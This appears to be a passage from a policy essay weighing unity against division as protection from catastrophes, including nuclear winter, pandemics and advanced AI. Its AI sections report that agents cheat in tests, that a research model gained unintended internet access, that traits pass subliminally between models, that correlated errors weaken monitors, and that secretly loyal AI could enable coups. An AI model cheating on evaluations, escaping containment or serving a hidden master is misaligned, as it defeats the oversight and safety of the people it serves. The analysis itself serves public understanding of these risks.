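The model reduces each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. A real government would probably cut exports first to feed its own citizens, as India did when it banned most wheat exports in May 2022 after a heatwave. But the model also doesn't let countries find new suppliers, which they would try to do. After the loss of sunlight, nearly half of all countries would end up in a different group of wheat-trading partners, so keeping trade going would mean building new routes during a famine.

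Estimates of the death toll vary hugely. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) quotes a 2022 projection that between 0.26 and 5.3 billion people could lack enough food two years after a nuclear war. Much of that range depends on the amount of soot, which governments decide in minutes and nobody can change afterwards, but some of it depends on what people do about food.

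Very few countries could manage alone in the worst case. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers whether the United States could build up food production without farms before its food stores ran out, if no crops grew anywhere and trade had stopped. It uses the United States because that country has unusually large stores for its population and an industrial base broad enough to keep working without imports, both of which most countries lack.

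### Islands as refuges

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who worked on the study of Covid-19 borders, had already ranked island nations as possible refuges from a much deadlier pandemic. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), they scored 20 of them on factors such as remoteness, population, and supplies of food and energy. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. When they later considered the loss of sunlight, the same three did well, along with Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. The sea around an island keeps it warmer than the middle of a continent, and all five are far from the likely targets of a nuclear war or close to good fishing.

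In *Islands as Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2019), Alexey Turchin and Brian Green also look at smaller and more remote places. They note that people on islands such as Easter Island survived for centuries without outside contact. They think islands would be especially useful against disease, but birds could still carry a germ there, and a tsunami could destroy a settlement.

A modern island depends on ships in ways Easter Island did not. New Zealand grows far more food than its people eat, but its tractors, milk tankers and fishing boats run on imported fuel, and its only oil refinery stopped refining in 2022. Suppose a country has enough diesel for 90 days of normal use, and needs only a tenth as much diesel per day for growing and moving food. If it reserves its diesel for that purpose, the stock will last 900 days, or about two and a half years, but a nuclear winter might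 last ten years.

Spare parts are harder to ration, because one missing component, such as a pump seal, can stop a power station. Boyd and Wilson have argued that New Zealand should prepare for a long interruption of trade, which might mean growing crops for biofuel, electrifying farm machinery and making essential parts locally. These would all cost more than importing, and the main beneficiaries might be people outside New Zealand, so other countries have a reason to help pay.

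Some people are already isolated by accident. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that some people go months without outside contact, and others have several years' worth of stored food. But even very remote places need supplies. In December 2020, Covid-19 reached Antarctica, where 36 people at a Chilean base tested positive after a navy ship visited.

### Settlements in space

A settlement on Mars would be better quarantined than any island. The journey takes more than six months, so nearly every fast-acting disease would cause symptoms on the way, and good launch opportunities come only once every 26 months. The settlement would also survive an asteroid that struck the Earth.

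But Toby Ord argues in his book *The Precipice* that settling other planets protects only against risks confined to one planet. War, tyranny and some diseases could spread between planets, and a few conceivable disasters would destroy them all at once. Planets can share a weakness, as the five groups did in the earlier example, and settling them would cost far more.

A settlement would also have to survive without Earth. A base that imported its medicines and electronics would slowly fail after the disaster it was meant to outlast. Shelters on Earth would be cheaper to build for a long time, since even Antarctica has breathable air.

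Daniel Deudney objects that space settlements could make humanity less safe. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that independent societies on different worlds would grow apart, perhaps until they no longer saw each other as the same kind of being, and would have few ways of restraining one another. They would also have enormously destructive weapons, since the technology for pushing an asteroid away from a planet can also be used to push one towards it.

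A small research station would be unlikely to start a war with Earth or to rebuild civilisation by itself. A settlement large and advanced enough to rebuild civilisation is the kind that Deudney fears, so settlements that offer more protection also pose more of the danger he describes.

### What it takes to switch

Governments have to separate on weak evidence, because strong evidence usually comes too late. Suppose that closing a border does a country 1 unit of harm and prevents 100 units if the danger is real. The country should close its border whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. But if it closes each time the chance is just over 1%, nearly 99 out of 100 closures will be unnecessary, and people may start ignoring the orders long before a real danger arrives. Milder measures, such as testing travellers or asking them to wait a few days, let a government act early without trying people's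 patience as much.

Food stocks have to be in place beforehand. The world rarely has more than a year's supply, so in a ten-year winter stocks could only feed people until other food became available. It is therefore also important to test the seaweed farms and sugar factories that would produce that food in advance.

Rules for closing a border should specify what may still cross it. New Zealand closed its border to nearly all foreign travellers in March 2020 to keep out COVID-19, but its farmers kept exporting. In April, New Zealand and Singapore promised each other not to restrict exports of a list of essential goods, including food and medical supplies.

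Rules for reopening matter just as much, because governments tend to keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. North Korea shut its borders in January 2020 and did not let its own citizens abroad come home until August 2023. Democracies can go too far as well. In April 2022 New Zealand's High Court ruled that the lottery for places in quarantine had unjustifiably kept some citizens out of their own country. It would help if closures expired unless a legislature renewed them, and if governments published a condition for reopening, such as the share of people vaccinated.

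Finally, groups must still trust each other while they are apart. During the influenza epidemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa offered to send medical help to Western Samoa, but its New Zealand administrator, who resented the American quarantine, did not accept it. Samoans remembered his failures for decades, and New Zealand's prime minister formally apologised in 2002. Fabiano and Caleiro expect groups to merge again when the danger falls, but they don't explain why people who had just learned to favour their own side would want to. Reuniting would be easier for people who had received food or vaccine from the other side while they were apart.

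### Dangers that move too fast

Intercontinental missiles take about half an hour to arrive, so nobody can leave an alliance or evacuate a city after the launch. The famine after a nuclear war would develop over months, so countries would have some time to reorganise their food supplies. Computer failures can happen almost as quickly as a missile strike. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty 2024 update after 78 minutes, but computers had already crashed by then. Only computers that were offline during those minutes or ran different software were safe.

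Even a permanent tyranny that arrived slowly might defeat a plan to separate in an emergency, because a world regime would not allow its provinces to leave. The ability to separate has to belong to the groups that might need it, not to the central authority.

The hardest case is a germ that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill. Suppose nobody notices the germ in the earlier example until day 60. By then, the country with 10,000 visitors a day will almost certainly be infected, and even the island with 1,000 has a 94% chance of being infected. To keep the chance below 10%, an island could admit no more than about 38 visitors a day, and it would have to keep that limit permanently because it would have no warning of when to start.

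## Advanced AI as a test of the competing views

An AI system that escaped its developer's control might be as hard to notice as a germ with a long incubation period, and closing a border would not keep it out. But AI could also help a small group take over a country, and perhaps every country. Any border that still worked would then help protect people from that group.

Advanced AI supports arguments for both unity and division. One careless or malicious developer might harm everybody, and developers racing each other have a reason to be careless, so there is a case for making decisions jointly. But there is also a case for keeping several developers and governments, because systems built on the same model can all fail together, and whoever controls the best system could become too powerful for anyone to restrain.

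### The least careful developer

Preventing an escape is a weakest-link good. If one laboratory loses control of a system that could kill everyone, it makes no difference how careful the other laboratories were.

Existing AI systems vary widely in how well they behave. The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, cheat in 25 scenarios. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, in 50.9%. One of Google's models cheated in 8.0% of runs and another in 62.8%, so knowing who built a system isn't enough to know how far to trust it. Cheating in a test is far less serious than killing someone, but the world would be safer if every model behaved as well as the best one.

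The number of people who could do harm is also growing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate of 5- to 10-fold. If using AI for some dangerous task costs $10 million today, in three years it would cost about $4,600 at the 13-fold rate, or $80,000 at the fivefold rate, which a small terrorist group could still afford.

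Anyone can download an open model, and downloaded copies cannot be recalled. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the most advanced models.

Building the most advanced models is still very expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that a large Huawei data centre in China has only 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A world agreement could probably monitor the few organisations that can build such models, but it could hardly monitor everyone with a good home computer, so it would have to catch dangerous abilities before a developer released a model.

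### When a divided movement loses

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, make a mathematical argument for unity. They describe a political struggle between people who want AI to assist human workers and people who want it to replace them. They think the first side is losing partly because people already harmed by AI get little help from people it will harm later. In 2022, for instance, many illustrators decided to wait and see because AI art was still poor. A year later it was good enough to take away many artists' incomes.

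In the model, two movements fight a series of battles. The pro-human movement has m parts and its opponents have n. The pro-human movement wins the whole struggle once it has won n more battles than it has lost, and it is beaten once it has lost m more than it has won. The opponents have s times as much strength in total, and each side divides its strength equally among its parts. The chance that the pro-human movement wins a given battle is

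p = 1 / (1 + sm/n),

and its chance of winning the whole struggle is

q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) if sm equals n. Splitting up lets a movement survive more defeats, but it also makes each part weaker. The table shows the movement's chances against opponents in ten parts.

| Opponents' total strength | United | Two parts | Four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (s = 1) | 90% | 96% | 97% |
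| Twice as great (s = 2) | 80% | 84% | 62% |
| Five times as great (s = 5) | 50% | 17% | 0.1% |

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best whenever the threat is strong enough. Against weaker opponents, their own formula favours some division.

The members of the movement don't need to be altruists. Each pays a cost of c to join a more united movement and, if it wins, gains b in every later year. If q₀ and q₁ are the chances of winning before and after uniting, and r is the rate at which members discount the future, uniting is worthwhile when

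(q₁ − q₀) × b / (eʳ − 1) > c.

With s at 5, merging two parts raises the chance of victory from 17% to 50%. If b is 1 and r is 0.05, each member should be willing to give up as much as 6.5 to merge. If r is 1, so that next year counts for little more than a third as much as this year, the limit falls to 0.19. Members may also refuse to merge because they underestimate the threat, think the struggle is hopeless, or expect to gain from the other side's victory.

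The model leaves out most of what supporters of division worry about. Its separate parts never help each other, a united movement never chooses the wrong goal, and no ambitious leader takes it over. It also describes a contest between two opponents, but a laboratory accident can happen without an opponent. The model is a good argument for a broad coalition against a powerful industry, but it gives little support to a common government.

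### From narrow bans to a pause

The AI industry has begun asking for limits. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down or pause together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September, within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development.

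*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes four levels of international agreement that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out, from the easiest to the hardest.

1. Countries ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They set a speed limit for AI systems that can build improved versions of themselves.
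4. They substantially slow all AI development, or pause it.

Self-interest explains much of this order. A government gains almost nothing by letting strangers make biological weapons, so it loses little by agreeing to a ban. A speed limit requires a government to give up something that a rival could use against it.

Amodei thinks that slowing AI progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He compares this slowdown to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. But after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze the number of their missile launchers, both fitted more warheads to each missile. If countries capped the computing power used to train a model, developers could similarly look for ways to get more out of the same amount.

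*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, is meant to close this gap. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips, limit the scale of training, and restrict research that could make those limits useless. Inspectors can find a large data centre fairly easily because it uses as much electricity as a town, but finding a few researchers with a clever idea is much harder and would require the sort of surveillance that makes people fear a world authority.

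America and China have started with far less. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that, at a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. The two countries used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement about "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and a Chinese statement about AI.

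Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work.

These agreements, like the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, help rivals avoid a war that neither wants. But an incident channel doesn't limit what anyone may build.

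*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also made promises to their own government in September, when they signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices. The accord does not apply to Chinese companies. A new campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

### One project for the world

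A single international project could go further than a treaty by replacing the competing developers. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought look to Intelsat as a precedent. The United States and other countries founded the organisation in 1964 to run communications satellites. America at first held more than half of the votes, which made it willing to take part, and a later agreement capped every member's share at 40%.

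Merging rival AI projects would end the race among them. But a mistake could then affect the world's only advanced system, and anyone who gained control of the merged project would face no rival of equal power. In Park and Tegmark's model, a united movement beats ten separate opponents whose combined strength equals its own 90% of the time, but if those opponents merge, its chance falls to 50%. People outside a single AI project might find it similarly hard to resist.

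Even much looser cooperation worries some people. Leading developers have discussed creating a new safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New Safety Body* (2026). Amodei wants the American government to exempt developers from some antitrust restrictions, which normally prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Gomez has a commercial interest too, since his competitors would be writing the rules, but he is right that an agreement to go slowly can also protect the companies already ahead.

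### Systems that fail together

Many companies that seem independent build their products on the same few models. A hidden flaw in one model could therefore appear in hospitals, banks and government offices at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

Flaws can also pass from one model to another in ways that are very hard to detect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a copy of the original model on those numbers, it developed the same preference, although the numbers never mentioned owls. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the second model was built from a different base model, which is a good reason not to build every system from the same one.

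Buying AI models from different companies gives only partial protection against shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

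Having one model monitor another is one of the main methods for supervising AI, but it works less well when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of sabotage attempts. Adding an equally good monitor whose mistakes were independent of the first's would reduce the share that both miss to 1%. But if the second monitor misses 60% of what the first one misses, 6% of attempts will still go undetected.

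Lerner's point that backups need different assumptions applies here. This might mean combining monitors from several developers with human inspectors and simple controls that don't use AI, such as cutting a computer off from the internet.

### Seizing power without followers

A coup normally needs many people to go along with it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

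In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could secretly build systems that appear to serve everyone but are loyal to their builder. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

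They recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties. They also want several parties to have access to the most powerful systems, so that no single group has a decisive advantage. An army that bought its AI from several suppliers would be harder to turn against its own country than one that bought all its AI from a single supplier.

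The promise Trump and Xi made about military AI could help a little against a coup, since a person who takes part in a decision can refuse. But one loyal officer approving the actions of ten thousand drones would satisfy the agreement's wording. To protect people from a coup, a government would have to involve many humans in these decisions who do not all owe their jobs to the same person.

This is the strongest argument about AI in favor of division. It is a reason to divide power within each country as well as between countries. If a single company controlled advanced AI in each of two rival countries, the world would still be divided, but the citizens of both countries would be at risk.

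### What rivals will do for themselves

People who rely on incentives would rather make safety profitable than wait for developers to become kinder or for governments to merge. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, assesses how far the economics of public goods applies to AI safety. A company that makes its AI safer pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to do too little.

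They find that AI safety includes all three standard kinds of public good. A breakthrough in proving mathematically that software works as intended would be a best-shot good, because everyone could use it once one team had made it. Monitoring AI development everywhere is a weakest-link good, because it is only as effective as the monitoring in the least monitored place. Common safety standards are an aggregate-effort good, because they depend on the combined efforts of many countries, and developers might move to any country that stayed out.

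As with asteroid defence, one country with enough at stake may pay for a breakthrough by itself. But self-interest works badly when developers are racing.

Suppose two companies compete to build a powerful system, and being first is worth 10. If they are equally careful, each has an even chance of winning, but a hasty company has an 80% chance of beating a careful one. The risk of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one is hasty, and 18% if both are. Each company would lose 20 in a disaster. One company's average payoff is as follows.

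| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Company is hasty | 8 − 2 = 6 | 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 |

Haste pays better whatever the rival does, so two selfish companies will both be hasty and get 1.4 each. Both would have preferred 4.6.

A little altruism seems to solve the problem. A company gains 1.4 by rushing but raises the risk of disaster by eight percentage points, so it will be careful if it values the harm to everyone else at more than 1.4 ÷ 0.08 = 17.5. That is less than the 20 the company itself would lose in a disaster, and most people would surely value the lives of eight billion others more highly.

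However, an altruist may also believe that the world will be much better off if the right company wins. Haste raises a company's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Let W be the extra good that the company thinks its own victory would do for the world. If it values the harm of a disaster to others at 100, it will still be hasty when

0.3W + 1.4 > 0.08 × 100, that is, when W > 22.

Concern for humanity may already have intensified the race to build advanced AI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2021, several of its former employees founded Anthropic because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. Both companies are now among the leaders of the race. Global altruism makes developers more careful only if they also trust their rivals or accept a rule that binds them all.

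In the example, a penalty of more than 1.4 for haste would make both companies careful without changing their motives. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested to the Associated Press that governments could hold AI companies responsible for the risks they create, or limit their access to electricity and water. A government can do this to companies in its own country, but restraining two companies in rival countries would require a treaty, and Wachter considers the necessary coordination "highly unrealistic" at present.

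### Stopping alone

Developers sometimes restrain themselves. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection.

This was a sensible response, and OpenAI made it without waiting for a treaty. But 11 days is about 3% of a one-year lead over open models, so the pause reduced that lead very little. A developer would find it far harder to stop for a year while its closest rivals carried on. OpenAI also had to discover the problem and admit it, which a less careful company might not have done.

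One company's example can spread to others. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators offices, laptops and nearly the same access as employees, whatever other companies did. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called this a great idea and said his company would do the same. By mid-September, OpenAI had also been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

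Huamani and Chan quote Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who warns that companies would still control such arrangements until they publish firm commitments. An evaluator who depends on a company for office space and access may well hesitate to annoy it.

### Safety work that makes AI stronger

Rivals might help each other by sharing safety research, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety and capability are often entangled, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". Research that shows how a model works can help people supervise it, but it can also help them build a more powerful one.

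Making a system more reliable also makes it more useful, so people may use it more. If a new technique halves the risk of each use but leads people to use the system four times as often, the total risk doubles.

Rivals can share some safety work without much worry. Blomquist and colleagues list tests for dangerous behaviour, tools for detecting harmful content, plans for responding to incidents, and mechanisms for shutting a system down. Research on giving AI the right goals, or on supervising systems cleverer than their supervisors, is harder to share because it can require advanced models and can improve them. Trusted intermediaries might pass on the principles while keeping sensitive details secret. A country outside the main rivalry could perhaps do this, but the countries with the most advanced AI are the ones competing.

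Entanglement also makes it easy to mislead people. A company can present ordinary product improvements as safety research, and outsiders may not be able to tell the difference.

Calling AI safety a global public good also has political drawbacks. The few companies and governments that create most of the danger may feel less responsible for it if everyone is responsible. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules are a way to keep them behind. Blomquist and colleagues note that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food mostly began within countries and became international later. National rules for AI could begin sooner than a treaty and would make it clear who has to obey. But they might not spread in time, because nuclear safety improved after accidents that the world could survive, and an AI accident might not be survivable.

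### How many developers would be safest

On the fourth view, the right structure depends on the risk. Having several different AI systems limits the damage from bad medical advice, much as having separate regulators did with thalidomide. But each extra developer increases the risk that a system will escape and harm everyone.

| AI risk | What should be common | What should stay separate |
|---|---|---|
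| A dangerous system escapes | Limits on development and tests before release | Evaluators with different methods |
| Attackers use AI to make weapons | Bans on giving that kind of help | Very little |
| Developers cut corners to win | A speed limit that binds all the leaders | The developers themselves |
| Many systems fail at once | Prompt warnings about incidents | Models, monitors and backups |
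| A small group seizes power | A rule that AI must not help with coups | Developers, military suppliers and governments |

Common limits and separate developers can support each other. Suppose, using invented figures, that each developer has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills everyone, and that the chance of somebody using AI to seize permanent power is 9% divided by the number of developers, because rivals can resist.

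| Developers | Fatal accident | Seizure of power | Total | Total if limits halve each developer's accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 2.3% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.9% | 10.5% | 5.8% |

Total risk is lowest with three developers if they have no common limits, and with four if they do. Limits that make each developer more careful therefore allow the world to have more developers, which protects it better against tyranny. But if competition doubled each developer's accident risk, the lowest total risk would be 8.5%, with two developers. That is only slightly lower than the risk with one developer, so a race can remove most of the benefit of division.

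### Where the two demands conflict

If developers know that their models must all pass the same test, they will train the models to pass it, and every model may end up with the same undetected fault. A common minimum standard would be safer if several evaluators kept their methods secret and any one of them could block a release. This would sometimes delay a harmless product, but a delay matters little when a mistake could kill everyone.

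Enforcement raises a harder problem, because an inspectorate that could shut down any data centre would have powers that a tyrant could abuse, as would an inspectorate for biological laboratories. Deudney's idea for nuclear weapons might work here too. The inspectorate could have the power to stop training runs but not to start them, and it could be barred from having any advanced AI beyond what it needed for inspections.

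Governments will also want exemptions for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. An agreement that bound only private companies would be much easier to negotiate, but it would leave out the systems most useful in a coup. It could also leave a government's secret project as the only one free to go at full speed.

Open models create the sharpest conflict between the competing views, because releasing a model to everyone makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI but also helps anyone who wants to make a weapon. Whether to release an ability probably depends on how many people would have to misuse it to cause a catastrophe. One person with help designing a deadly germ may be enough, so developers should keep that ability out of every public model, wherever they are based. But the ability to write software or check a government's accounts protects people best when millions of them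 have it. Excluding only the dangerous abilities may be difficult, because a model that is good enough at biology to find cures may also be good enough to design diseases.
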